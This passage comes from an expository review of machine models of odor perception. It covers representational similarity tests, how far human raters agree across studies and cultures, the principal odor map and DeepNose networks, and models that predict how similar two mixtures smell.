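Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter rule can only lower the scores. The trend with model size is better evidence, because shrinking all scores in proportion would not change it. For neighbor overlap, the average correlation with language-model size was 0.91 with lengths ignored, 0.74 at t = 1 and 0.29 at the strictest setting tested. For the trees, the corresponding correlations were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.13. Larger models thus agree more about which items belong together, but the evidence that they also agree more about exact distances is much weaker.

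The claim about global relations is less secure than the claim about distances. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues calculate that these links make up about 88 percent of the tree links that vision and language models share. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbor measure, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between the two. In the four-odor example, likewise, both shared links, AB and CD, join nearest neighbors, and the trees differ on the only link that connects the two pairs. Connecting links like this one do match more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the pairings that Shi and colleagues examined, but the team could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

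### Small sets test only coarse agreement

The meaning of a neighbor score also depends on how many items are in the set. In a small set, an item may have the same nearest neighbor in two models because nothing closer is available. A photograph of a car, for example, might have only one other vehicle to match with. If a million photographs were added, its nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

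Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when they let the number of neighbors grow to 1 percent of the set. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the stricter test, since the tenth-nearest item is much closer in a larger set. But in Koepke and colleagues' larger sets, the overlap between two vision models, or two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

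Smell datasets are at the small end of this range. In a set of 74 molecules, ten neighbors are about a seventh of the set. High overlap at that scale could mean the model separates fruity smells from sulfurous ones, but it would be weak evidence that the model distinguishes one fruit from another as people do.

### Four checks for a claim about smell

A claim that a model organizes smells as people do needs a chance baseline, a conventional chemistry baseline, an estimate of human reliability and a test on held-out data. Huang and Sun's audit includes all four.

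For the chance baseline, Huang and Sun keep the human distances fixed, shuffle which molecule each of the model's points belongs to, and recompute RSA 2,000 times. To estimate uncertainty, they resample whole molecules and rebuild the distances each time. A set of 63 molecules gives 1,953 pairs, but each molecule appears in 62 of them, so a single odd molecule can affect many distances at once. Treating the pairs as independent observations, a common mistake, would make the result look far more certain than it is.

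It is easy to beat chance when predicting smell, because ordinary chemistry already predicts some of it. *GraphNOSE* (2026) tested a neural network for smell by predicting each molecule's odor labels from its 50 nearest neighbors. The network's learned representation scored 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. Molecular fingerprints scored 0.80, so they achieved about four-fifths of the network's improvement over guessing. The comparison used only one split of the data.

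The chemistry baseline also has to be strong, or a learned model may get credit for information that the baseline left out. Huang and Sun combine 217 computed chemical properties with fingerprints that record handedness and so can distinguish the two forms of carvone.

A model's low score should be judged against how well people agree with one another, because a model can't agree closely with all of them if they disagree. Huang and Sun split the participants randomly into two halves, work out an arrangement of smells from each half, and compare the two with RSA, repeating this 1,000 times. A model could score higher than the two halves do with each other, partly because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them. But if the halves agree well and the model still scores low, noisy ratings are unlikely to be the main reason.

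Held-out data matter most when researchers use human answers to fit or choose a model. With 768 weights and 74 molecules, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any set of ratings exactly, including random ones. Huang and Sun divide the molecules into five groups, fit the probe on four and predict the fifth, then repeat this with ten different divisions. RSA has no weights to fit, but a researcher who picks the layer or chemical properties that best match human judgments has also fitted the model to those judgments and needs new molecules to test it.

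Mixtures require more care because the same molecule can appear in both training and test mixtures. Huang and Sun used 222 two-part mixtures of food odorants and reserved 11 odorants for testing. They had to discard 101 mixtures that combined a training odorant with a test odorant, which left 101 for training and only 20 for testing. They tried 5,000 other ways to divide the odorants, but none kept as many mixtures on both sides, so their test of new mixtures depends on a single division of the data.

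## How far people agree with each other about smells

A model can match human smell perception only to the extent that people perceive smells alike. Individuals differ a good deal, but group averages are stable. Even so, separate studies of the same molecules agree less than that stability would suggest.

### Stable averages from people who disagree

Huang and Sun ran their split-half test on three ratings: intensity, pleasantness and familiarity. They put the three on a common scale and treated each molecule as a point in three-dimensional space. The median RSA between halves was 0.743 for the 55 people in Keller and Vosshall's study and 0.855 for 1,119 people in the study by Bierling and colleagues. The second figure may be higher because about 120 people rated each odor in that study, compared with 55 in the first.

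Lee and colleagues trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate smells on 55 words, teaching each word with a reference smell. The panel rated the same samples twice, and the averages from the two rounds correlated at 0.80. To join, people had to pass a test on 20 common odors. One requirement was that their ratings correlate above 0.35 with their own earlier ratings, so a panelist could still give quite different answers from one session to the next.

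Averaging explains how inconsistent people can produce consistent results. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, and their differences are otherwise unrelated, the averages of two separate groups of N people correlate at about

R = N r / (1 + (N − 1) r)

*An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* reports that for 66 odors at two concentrations, the median correlation between two people's ratings was 0.68 for pleasantness and 0.36 for intensity. For average ratings from groups of 27, about half of Keller and Vosshall's participants, the Spearman-Brown formula gives correlations between groups of 0.98 for pleasantness and 0.94 for intensity. Two halves of a sample can therefore agree closely even when individuals differ a lot.

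Huang and Sun's three ratings are also among those people agree on more easily. In *Odorant Normative Data for Use in Olfactory Memory Experiments*, Moss, Miles and colleagues (2016) had 100 people rate odors from a set of 200 on ten measures. The raters agreed well enough for general use on only four: familiarity, intensity, pleasantness and irritability. A space built from finer qualities might be less stable.

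### Why two studies agree less than two halves of one

Huang and Sun also compared the two studies with each other. On the 63 molecules that both included, the RSA between the two studies' distances was only 0.331, with a 95 percent interval from 0.204 to 0.507.

This is consistent with the split-half figures, because a random split changes only the people. Both halves smell the same samples at the same strength and answer the same questions in the same language. If a sample is contaminated or a question is confusing, it affects both halves alike and counts as agreement. Contamination is common. Lee and colleagues analyzed 50 of their purchased samples and found that impurities alone caused the smell in 18.

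The two studies differed in their participants and settings. Keller and Vosshall tested people from the New York area in a hospital clinic. Bierling and colleagues recruited mostly young adults in Germany, most of whom smelled the odors at home from small plastic containers. The table shows how well ratings agree on each scale, using correlations from three sets of odors.

| Rating | Same person a week later (6 odors) | Two different people (66 odors) | Averages of the two studies (56 odors) |
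|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity | 0.70 | not available | 0.58 |
| Intensity | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Intensity ranks last in every column. The first column probably overstates how consistent people are, because Bierling and colleagues chose four of the six retest odors for their extreme ratings, such as the most and least pleasant.

The figure of 0.28 is very low, probably because the two studies handled odor strength differently. Bierling and colleagues diluted each odor so that all would smell about equally strong. Keller and Vosshall presented most molecules at the same two dilutions, so some were overpowering and others had no smell at all. Huang and Sun gave intensity the same weight as pleasantness and familiarity in both datasets. A large part of each distance in Bierling's German data therefore came from the small differences in strength left after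 dilution. Huang and Sun mention differences in participants, procedure and averaging as possible causes of the low agreement, but they did not test any of them.

Intensity ratings also differ between groups within a single study. Every participant in the German study smelled 4-decanolide, and its average intensity rating was 59 in one group that tested at home and 70 in another.

The figure of 0.331 may not be typical of smell studies either. Kepple and Koulakov (2017), in *Constructing an olfactory perceptual space and predicting percepts from molecular structure*, compared five collections of odor descriptions. For molecules shared by two collections, the use of "floral" and "fruity" correlated highly except in pairings with Keller and Vosshall's data. Kepple and Koulakov suggest that the untrained participants in that study may have been unsure of the words. Familiarity and pleasantness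 are easier to rate, but comparing two other studies might still give a higher figure.

### Different receptors and different uses of words

Keller and Vosshall note that people perceive smells differently partly because they have different sets of working smell receptors. Androstadienone, a steroid in human sweat, had the third most variable intensity ratings of all the stimuli in their study. Variants of the gene for one receptor, OR7D4, partly explain why some people find this steroid strong and others barely notice it.

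People also differ in how they use words to describe smells. Keller and Vosshall's participants could apply any of 20 descriptors to each of 1,000 stimuli. One person applied descriptors 508 times in total, and another 9,678 times. Three people never used "fish", while one used it for more than half of the stimuli. A model trained on one person's labels would learn that person's habits with words as well as how they perceive the smells.

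Differences in what people smell are hard to separate from differences in how they use words. Lee and colleagues found that panelists agreed well on "garlic" and "nutty" but poorly on "musk", and they suggest that genetic differences may contribute. But people also mean different things by the word. Keller and Vosshall's participants used "musky" for unpleasant body odors and gave their highest musky rating to isovaleric acid, which they also rated the sweatiest. Perfumers use it for sweet, powdery smells. If a model places musks where perfumers do, its distances could fail to match the descriptors untrained people choose, even if everyone smells the same thing.

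### Names vary more across cultures than preferences

Speakers of English and Dutch usually name a smell after its source, as in "like lemon". The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people of the Malay Peninsula, have about a dozen words for qualities of smell. According to *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*, one of these words covers the smell of blood, raw fish and raw meat, and another covers flowers, perfumes and bearcats.

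In *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) had 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers name 37 single-molecule odors. The Jahai gave 22 different answers in total and the Dutch gave 707. Jahai speakers took about two seconds to start answering, while Dutch speakers took more than 13. The Jahai also agreed with each other more than the Dutch did about what to call each odor.

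The researchers chose smells to suit Jahai vocabulary, which may have helped the Jahai speakers. But in an earlier experiment by Majid and Burenhult that used odors familiar to Westerners, such as chocolate and petrol, ten Jahai men still agreed with each other more than ten English speakers did. The choice of odors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Majid and colleagues also filmed participants' faces during the first two seconds of each smell. Six of 11 facial movements occurred with broadly the same odors in both groups, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.52. The researchers conclude that the two groups had the same initial emotional reactions. "Similar" would be safer than "same", because the correlations are moderate and the other five movements showed no reliable match. Still, the groups differed far less in their reactions than in the names they gave the smells.

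A much broader study points the same way. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, asked 225 people from nine non-Western cultures to put ten odors in order from most to least pleasant. Some were hunter-gatherers and others lived in cities. The researchers added ratings from Keller and Vosshall's New Yorkers as a tenth group and divided the variation in ranks into parts:

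- The average rank of each odor over everybody accounted for 41 percent, which is the part that the molecule explains.
- Each culture's departures from those averages accounted for 6 percent.
- The remaining 54 percent was individual, a mixture of personal taste and noise. (The figures add to 101 because of rounding.)

Even the 6 percent overstates the effect of culture. When the researchers shuffled people between cultures at random, "culture" still explained 2 percent.

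The study compared individuals using Kendall's τ, the share of odor pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.32 for two people from the same culture and 0.28 for two people from different cultures. Those averages correspond to ordering about 66 and 64 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

However, the molecule's share depends on which odors the researchers chose. They wanted odors that ranged from foul to pleasant, and the average ratings of their ten were more spread out than those of 99.8 percent of random sets. People agree more about how vanilla compares with sweaty feet than about how two fruits compare, so the molecule's share would probably have been below 41 percent with a more typical set.

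Rankings also hide some cultural differences, because two cultures can rank smells in the same order even if one likes every smell more than the other does. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) asked 394 people in Tanzania, Pakistan, Papua and Scotland to rate 11 odors. The order was similar everywhere, but the cultures differed in how high they rated the odors and in how much their members agreed with each other. Kowal and colleagues also report that an earlier five-culture study, *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?* by Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), found that familiarity was the strongest predictor of pleasantness. Culture could therefore affect preferences through the foods and plants that people know.

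The effect of culture also depends on what people are rating. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, collected ratings on 12 scales in 16 regions. For each person and each scale j, they calculated how far the person's ratings p lay above or below the average p̄ for the same odor, and then averaged over all M odors:

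Fⱼ = (1/M) Σᵢ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢⱼ)

Region explained 9.6 percent of the variation in these profiles. On individual scales, it explained 17 percent for intensity, 8 percent for pleasantness, and between 3 and 5 percent for six others, including "bitter" and "edible". These profiles partly reflect how people use a scale. Someone who rates every smell ten points stronger than average has an unusual profile, even though the differences between their ratings are typical. Drnovsek and colleagues therefore also compared how similar the odors were to one another in each person's ratings, which is closer to comparing perceptual spaces. Region explained 8.2 percent of the variation in these similarities.

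A model trained on English descriptors learns categories that another language may not have, while one trained on which smells people find pleasant learns preferences that are more widely shared.

### How many dimensions smell has

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the space that a model should match. Most analyses find that the main direction in it runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Kepple and Koulakov found this in three collections that describe molecules in words. They set the distance between two molecules i and j by the number of words they share:

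Eᵢⱼ = | Oᵢⱼ / √(Oᵢᵢ Oⱼⱼ) − 1 |

Oᵢⱼ is the number of words that molecules i and j share, and Oᵢᵢ is the number of words that describe molecule i. Two molecules with four words each and two in common are 0.5 apart, and two with no words in common are 1 apart. The researchers joined the molecules into a network with these distances and used a method called Isomap to lay it out in a flat space with as few dimensions as possible.

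Six dimensions were nearly enough to recover the original words. Kepple and Koulakov could work out a molecule's words from those of its neighbors, with at most one error, for 91 percent of molecules in Flavornet, the smallest collection, and for 86 and 84 percent in the other two. Adding more dimensions helped little.

This result depends on the word list, because a space can't have more dimensions than the number of descriptors people rated. Across the five collections, those with more words generally had more dimensions. Keller and Vosshall's data, with 20 descriptors, were almost one-dimensional. Pleasantness ratings varied more than the others, and many descriptors correlated with them. "Sweet", "flower" and "bakery" went with pleasant smells, and "decayed" and "sweaty" with unpleasant ones.

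The number of dimensions also depends on the method of counting. Mascart, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, used canonical correlation analysis to compare two neural networks that predict odor descriptors, and found about 21 shared dimensions. This analysis ignores the scale of each dimension, so a faint distinction between two kinds of mint can count as much as the difference between pleasant and foul. Isomap keeps the directions that matter most for distance. The two counts therefore measure different things, and smell could have six large dimensions and many small ones. Chance correlations can also add to the count of 21 unless researchers correct for them.

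Some researchers describe smell as a set of categories instead of a continuous space. Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla, whose 2013 paper Huang and Sun cite, reached this view with non-negative matrix factorization. This method describes each smell as a sum of a few basic profiles, such as fruity or minty, and never subtracts one. It therefore can't produce a single axis from "pleasant" to "unpleasant", and it tends to find separate groups. Isomap, by contrast, assigns continuous coordinates even to smells that fall into clear groups. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether real gaps separate the groups. Trade collections are poor evidence for that because they contain so many fruity molecules and so few of some other kinds.

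Another proposal is that smell space is hyperbolic, meaning that the amount of space grows exponentially with distance from the center. A circle with a radius of 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat surface and about 466 on a standard hyperbolic one. Such a space suits branching categories, for example if "floral" divides into jasmine, rose and lavender and each of these divides again. Isomap can't rule this out, since it places the data in flat space and may need extra dimensions to make up for the curvature.

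RSA avoids much of this dispute because it uses only the order of the distances and doesn't require a flat space. But the choice of ratings still matters, because a model could match a space made from ratings of pleasantness, intensity and familiarity without distinguishing jasmine from rose. Direct similarity judgments don't depend on a word list, but Mascart and colleagues consider the resulting human odor space too simple.

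### What a model should have to match

Suppose a model knew the true average rating of every molecule. It would still score below 1 against real data, because a limited number of people supplied the ratings. If two random halves agree at r and their errors are independent, the best expected score against the full average is about

√( 2r / (1 + r) )

This gives 0.92 for Keller and Vosshall's data and 0.96 for Bierling and colleagues' data. The calculation is only approximate for distances, and Huang and Sun don't treat their split-half figures as ceilings. Even so, the molecular models and chemical codes in their audit scored at most 0.158, far below either value.

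These ceilings apply to one set of samples and questions. The 0.331 between studies is a better comparison for a claim about human perception in general. A model that matched each study at that level would do about as well as a different group of people tested under different conditions. That standard would be low for a model fitted to one of the studies, but reasonable for a model that had never received human ratings.

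A typical individual is an easier standard than either. Lee and colleagues tested whether their model came closer to the panel average than the median panelist did. By the same reasoning as before, if two people's ratings correlate at r, one person's ratings correlate with the true average at about √r. For intensity, where r is 0.36, that gives 0.60. A model that reached 0.65 would predict the average better than that person but still leave more than half of its variation unexplained. The comparison is informative, but "human-level" here means as good as one typical person, which is well short of the ceiling.

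Mascart and colleagues set a similar standard for free-text descriptions. They collected 4,324 pairs of descriptions, each pair from two trade sources describing the same molecule. They count a machine's description as human-quality if it matches one source's description as closely as the other source's does. The paired human descriptions averaged 59 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap. However, a language model had first turned the original phrases into full sentences, which may have given the descriptions some wording in common.

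A model trained only on molecules should match the average person's ratings rather than an individual's, because a molecule's structure contains no information about who is smelling it. Such a model can't predict that one person will find androstadienone strong and another will not. It also can't account for differences in how people use a rating scale. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* describes one participant who preferred to rate intensity at 100 and another who mostly stayed around 50. To predict individuals, a model needs data about them, and its accuracy is limited by how well each person's repeated ratings agree (0.63 for intensity after a week).

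The average is the fairer target for a model without such data, but for some molecules it matches no one's experience. If half the population rates a smell's strength at 80 and the other half at 10, the average is a moderate 45. Researchers can find these molecules by checking the spread of ratings, and score them separately.

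## Models trained on human descriptions of odors

The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge was an open contest to predict how people rate the smell of molecules. The organizers gave contestants Keller and Vosshall's ratings for 338 molecules, together with computed chemical properties, and scored the entries on 69 other molecules. According to *DREAMTools*, which describes the scoring software, contestants could submit predictions for each of 49 people or for the average and spread across all of them. *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best entries predicted intensity and pleasantness well, but that they successfully predicted only eight of the 19 descriptors, and these eight included "garlic" and "fish".

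Contestants used chemical properties that people had defined in advance. *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023, first released as a preprint in 2022) describes a neural network that learned the relevant properties itself, from more than ten times as many molecules. The resulting principal odor map is the best-known machine representation of smell.

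### From a molecule to 256 numbers

The network takes a molecule as a graph, a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom v starts with a short list of numbers, h_v, which records its element, its charge, how many hydrogens it carries and a few similar facts. Each bond has a list too, e_vw, which records whether it is single or double and whether it belongs to a ring. In a step called message passing, every atom's list is updated with information from its neighbors:

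new h_v = U( h_v , Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) )

The sum runs over all atoms w bonded to v, and training adjusts the functions M and U. Without its hydrogens, methyl acetate, a simple ester, is a chain of carbon, carbon, oxygen and carbon, with another oxygen double-bonded to the second carbon. After one round, the list for the chain oxygen reflects the two carbons beside it. After two rounds, it also reflects the other oxygen, so the network can treat the chain oxygen as part of an ester, the group responsible for many fruity smells.

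A molecular fingerprint gives every fragment equal weight, but training lets the network give more weight to the fragments that matter for smell.

After several rounds, the network adds up the lists of all the atoms and passes the total through several ordinary layers. The last of these layers produces 256 numbers, z, and these are the principal odor map. A final step turns them into a probability for each of 138 descriptors:

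p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_j · z + b_j)))

Here w_j and b_j are the weights and the constant for descriptor j. The formula can only separate molecules by a flat boundary through the 256-dimensional space, with "fruity" on one side and "not fruity" on the other. To predict "fruity" correctly, the earlier layers have to place fruity molecules on the same side of a boundary. They have to do the same for the other 137 descriptors, so training builds the experts' categories into the map.

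The atom and bond lists don't record handedness, so the map puts the two forms of carvone at a single point.

In their preprint, Lee and colleagues trained the network on four-fifths of the roughly 5,000 GoodScents-Leffingwell molecules and tested it on the rest. They measured how often it ranked a molecule with a given descriptor above one without it. The network scored 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. A random forest, a conventional method that averages many decision trees, scored 0.85 using fingerprints, which is almost nine-tenths of the network's improvement over guessing. The published version reports that many different network designs did about equally well once properly tuned, so the graph design may not be essential.

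### How well the map fits its own labels

In the preprint, Lee and colleagues also grouped the labeled molecules by descriptor and measured the average distance between every two groups. Distances in the map correlated at 0.73 with distances in a space built from the labels, while distances between fingerprints correlated at −0.12. In the map, the average distance between molecules that shared a descriptor was 51 percent of the distance between molecules with the descriptor and molecules without it, compared with 68 percent for fingerprints.

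The network had trained on most of these molecules and their labels, so the 0.73 mainly shows that the training worked. The comparison also put fingerprints at a disadvantage, because the team first reduced each space to its two main directions, which discards most of the information in a fingerprint of 2,048 digits.

### The test on new molecules

Testing a model on molecules that nobody had described before gives much stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues started from a catalog of about a million chemicals for sale and removed those that were too expensive, possibly harmful or probably odorless. They then chose molecules whose smell would be hard to guess from similar molecules. Each one either resembled a known odorant but had a different predicted smell, or resembled none of the known odorants with a particular descriptor.

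Their trained panel of at least 15 people rated 400 of these molecules on 55 descriptors. The team dropped 42 for smelling too weak, 32 for known or suspected contamination, and three as duplicates or mistakes, which left 323.

Scoring required a correction for chance. Some descriptors, such as "sweet", apply so often that predictions scored above zero even when the team shuffled them among the molecules. The team therefore took each prediction p for molecule i and descriptor j and subtracted the average prediction for that descriptor over all N molecules:

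p′ᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − (1/N) Σₖ pₖⱼ

They did the same with the panelists' ratings. For each molecule, they then measured how well the network's 55 corrected numbers correlated with the panel average, and how well each panelist's did.

The network predicted each molecule's odor from its structure alone, while the panelists smelled the samples. It came closer to the panel average than the median panelist did for 53 percent of the molecules. A random forest trained on the same labels did so for 41 percent. A model exactly as good as the median panelist would reach 50 percent, and with 323 molecules the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the network was roughly level with a typical panelist. Lee and colleagues describe it the same way in their discussion.

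The network's lead over the random forest may partly reflect which molecules the team chose. The team favored molecules for which the network's prediction departed from chemical resemblance, and fingerprint models like the random forest depend on that resemblance. The gap would probably be smaller for molecules picked at random.

Neither the network nor the typical panelist came very close to the panel average. Both did best on molecules that contain sulfur, but the correlation there was only about 0.52, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

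Lee and colleagues also used the map's 256 numbers as inputs to simple linear models that predicted descriptors in other collections, the lowest concentration at which people can detect a smell, and the similarity judgments of Snitz and colleagues. These models matched or outperformed a conventional method based on chemical properties. So the map contains more than memorized labels, although fitting a model for each task required new human data.

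### Where the network failed

The network was better than the median panelist on 30 of the 55 descriptors, and it fell outside the range of individual panelists on only one, "musk". It did best on words with an obvious chemical basis, such as "garlic" (sulfur compounds) and "fishy" (amines, a group of nitrogen compounds). More training examples generally helped, but the network did well on some words with few examples, such as "fishy" and "camphoreous", and badly on others, such as "ozone" and "fermented".

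Musks belong to several unrelated chemical classes, including large rings, steroids and nitro compounds. Disagreement among the panelists about "musk" can't fully explain the network's failure, because that disagreement made the panel average harder to match for the panelists as well as the network.

The failure matters because musk may be a category that comes from the human nose rather than from chemistry. Lee and colleagues note that if the training data had contained no molecules with large carbon rings, they wouldn't expect the network to recognize a large-ring musk. A person who had smelled only nitro musks would presumably recognize one at the first sniff. Musk is a single smell to that person, but the network has to learn it one chemical class at a time from examples that people have labeled.

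Sell's triplets, sets of three molecules whose structures suggest the wrong pair will smell alike, test a similar weakness. In the preprint, the network had chosen the triplets. For a stricter test in the published paper, Lee and colleagues chose 41 triplets from the human descriptions without using the network. When panelists smelled the three molecules together, their ratings confirmed the unexpected pairing in 90 percent of cases. The network predicted it in 50 percent and the random forest in 19 percent.

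The network scored 50 percent, the same as chance. However, every triplet was chosen so that chemical resemblance suggests the wrong answer, which is why the random forest did much worse than chance. The network had learned enough about smell to offset this bias, but it couldn't reliably choose the right answer.

### What was in the bottles

A trace of a strong-smelling impurity can mask the smell of the labeled molecule. Lee and colleagues separated the ingredients of 50 samples and had people smell them one at a time. The labeled molecule alone caused the smell in 11 samples. Impurities alone caused it in 15, contributed strongly in five and slightly in 15, and the cause was unclear in the other four. One sample that the panel described as buttery got its smell from diacetyl, a well-known butter odorant.

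The team chose many of these samples because the network and the panel disagreed about them, so contamination is probably less common in the whole set. They estimate a serious contamination rate of 31.5 percent but removed only 32 molecules for this reason, so dozens of contaminated samples probably remained in the test.

Contamination can make the network look better or worse than it is. The team estimated that with pure samples its score would rise for six of the 50, fall for another six and stay the same for 21, and they couldn't tell for the rest. In one case both the panel and the network described a substance as piney and floral, but the pure molecule is only floral. The pine smell came from borneol, a closely related impurity, so the network's description fit the impure sample rather than the molecule. The network may have learned to include pine from the trade databases, if the experts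 who wrote them had smelled impure samples too.

Several details changed between the two versions of the study:

| | Preprint, 2022 | Published version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules scored | 320 | 323 |
| Network closer to the panel average than the median panelist | 53% | 53% |
| Descriptors on which it beat the median panelist | 32 of 55 | 30 of 55 |
| Samples whose smell came from impurities alone | 18 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
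| How the team chose the 41 triplets | With the network | Without the network |
| Closest equivalent in color | The international CIE color space | The Munsell color system |

The claim in the last row became weaker, because the CIE system predicts the color of a mixture of lights, while the Munsell system only gives each color a position. The published paper acknowledges that the odor map cannot predict mixtures.

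Outside researchers can check only part of this work because the team has not released the network's code or the structures of about 45 percent of the test molecules. Other groups therefore often use OpenPOM, an open replica that performs about as well. Three of the authors own shares in Osmo, a company that is commercializing the technology.

### Six odor spaces with a common source

If a very different network produced a similar map, that might be a sign of convergence. In *DeepNose*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2024) built a network that uses a molecule's shape but has no information about its bonds. They treat smell receptors as three-dimensional filters that each respond to certain shapes, much as some cells in the visual system respond to edges.

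DeepNose receives a molecule as a cube of small cells, 18 ångströms on each side, with the positions of its atoms marked. A molecule can reach a receptor at any angle, so the researchers present it in 640 orientations. The network passes each orientation through eight layers of learned filters and ends up with 96 features at eight positions in the cube. It then averages each feature k over orientations r and positions s:

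F_k = (1 / (640 × 8)) Σᵣ Σₛ a_k(r, s)

Rotating a molecule barely changes DeepNose's 96 averages. But rotation can't turn a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one, so the network can give the two mirror-image forms of carvone different features. Shuvaev and colleagues report different outputs for many such pairs, though those outputs aren't necessarily correct. On held-out molecules from four databases, DeepNose scored between 0.84 and 0.91, about as well as the best graph networks.

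Mascart and colleagues compared six odor spaces, including DeepNose and OpenPOM. Two others came from language models that they had trained further on written descriptions of smells, and two came directly from the descriptors in the GoodScents and Leffingwell databases, without a neural network. For each pair of spaces, they fitted a linear map from one to the other on 80 percent of the shared molecules. If A and B hold the positions of those molecules in the two spaces, the map is the matrix W that minimizes

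‖AW − B‖²

They then used W to predict positions for the other 20 percent. They predicted positions in OpenPOM from DeepNose's features with a correlation of 0.85. Predicting one language model's positions from the other's gave a similar correlation (0.86), and predicting the two descriptor-based spaces from the language models gave correlations between 0.62 and 0.72. Mascart and colleagues conclude that different ways of describing odors converge on shared dimensions.

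The figure of 0.85 shows that the result doesn't depend on how a molecule is written down, since one network works from bonds and the other from shapes. But it is weak evidence of convergence, because both networks learned from the same human labels. The principal odor map learned from GoodScents and Leffingwell, DeepNose from those two databases and two more, and the language models from descriptions in those two and a third, Arctander. All six spaces are therefore based largely on descriptions by the same trade experts.

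Testing on the held-out 20 percent doesn't remove this problem, because those molecules were new to the linear map but came from the databases that the networks had learned from. None of the six spaces is an unlearned chemical code, so the comparison also can't show how much of the agreement comes from chemistry alone. A more informative experiment would train two networks on descriptions from separate groups of people, ideally in different languages, and compare them on molecules that neither group had described.

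Mascart and colleagues do provide a chemical baseline for another model, CIRANO, which describes a molecule's smell in ordinary English. They trained a small network to turn chemical features into input for GPT-2, an older language model whose weights they left unchanged. They scored each description by its similarity to a human expert's, where 1 means identical. Descriptions of the same molecule by two different experts scored 0.58 on average, and descriptions of unrelated molecules scored 0.28. CIRANO scored 0.51 with DeepNose's learned features and 0.50 with 1,623 conventional chemical properties. The model therefore gets about three-quarters of the way from the score for unrelated molecules to the score for two experts, but it does almost as well without the learned features.

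### Mixtures

Knowing the position of each ingredient in an odor map isn't enough to predict how a mixture smells. Researchers usually test models on mixtures by having them predict how similar two mixtures smell to people.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested DeepNose on mixtures without training it on any. They averaged its 96 features over the ingredients of each mixture, and the distances between these averages correlated at 0.40 with people's judgments. The network had learned from words describing single molecules, so this result shows modest transfer to a new kind of human data.

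Other researchers train on the judgments themselves. POMMIX is a neural network that starts from positions in the principal odor map and learns to combine them, so that each ingredient's contribution can depend on the others. Dong, Wang and Tewari (2026) asked in *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* whether the task needs such a specialized network. They used the same 865 pairs of mixtures as POMMIX, 605 of which came from the studies by Snitz, Ravia and their colleagues.

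Their method is XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For each number in the odor map, they calculated the mean, variance, maximum and minimum over the ingredients of a mixture. This gave them one list, f, for each mixture. They then compared mixtures A and B in three ways:

f_A + f_B,  f_A × f_B,  |f_A − f_B|

Each operation works entry by entry, and swapping the two mixtures doesn't change the result. Suppose an entry is 0.9 for one mixture and 0.1 for the other. The absolute difference is 0.8, and a tree can use it with a single test, such as whether it is above 0.5. With only the two separate values, the tree would need many tests to determine how far apart they are.

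| Method | Input | Correlation with people's judgments | Agreement in order (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle measure from Snitz and colleagues | Conventional chemical properties | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost, mixtures described separately | Conventional chemical properties | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost, mixtures described separately | Odor map | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| POMMIX | Odor map, adjusted during training | 0.78 | 0.60 |
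| XGBoost with direct comparisons | Odor map, left unchanged | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Dong and colleagues describe XGBoost as competitive with POMMIX, which is fair because the two models' correlations differ by less than the variation between test sets. POMMIX is still better at ranking pairs. Most of XGBoost's improvement came from comparing the mixtures directly, and the absolute differences alone gave a correlation of 0.77.

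In the table, replacing conventional chemical properties with the odor map raised the correlation by only 0.02 when XGBoost received the mixtures separately. The benchmark doesn't test conventional properties with direct comparisons of the mixtures, so we can't tell whether the map is needed for the high scores. The researchers also split the pairs at random, so the same ingredients can occur in both training and test mixtures. They leave tests on unseen molecules to future work.

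A second DREAM contest was also about the similarity of mixtures. Dong and colleagues report that Satarifard and colleagues combined its best entries into a joint model. All of these trained systems use two kinds of human answers, the odor words used to build the map and the similarity judgments.

### Does it matter that the models skip the nose?

Some philosophers of science object that researchers who build such models look for chemical features that correlate with odor words, when they should look for the features that smell receptors detect. A feature can predict a smell without causing it. On this view, many of the famous exceptions to structure-odor rules arise only because chemists group molecules by features that the receptors don't detect.

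The objection draws on experiments by Poivet and colleagues, who exposed smell cells from mice to small sets of similar molecules and recorded which cells responded to each one. Grouping the molecules by the receptors they shared gave a different classification from standard chemistry. It placed some esters and ketones close together, though chemists put them in separate classes. When mice got used to one molecule, they also lost interest in others that activated the same receptors.

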